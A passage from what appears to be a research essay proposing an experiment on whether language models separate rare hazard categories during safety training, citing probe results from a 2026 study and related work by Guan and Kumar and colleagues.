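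If minority collapse is the cause, the two hazards should become harder to separate as general data grows, especially with strong weight decay. If the probes work equally well in every run but the replies get worse, the problem is in the readout. If the hazards merge only when they share a refusal, the identical replies are the cause. If the probes fail in every run but succeed after training on more varied examples, the model never learned the distinction from the original 20 examples.

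No published study appears to have run this full experiment, although some have run parts of it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained linear probes to identify ten types of harm among harmful prompts. Their AUCs ranged from 0.889 to 0.972, including 0.949 for suicide and self-harm, which had only 38 test prompts. This is good evidence that the model distinguished these hazards, but the average AUC was already 0.903 at the first block of layers, so much of the signal probably came from wording. The study did not vary how often each hazard appeared in training.

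Guan and colleagues varied the amount of safety data and also tested probes, but they did not test the probes on the same models at each amount of data. Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to doing so for small models, since Kumar and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor.
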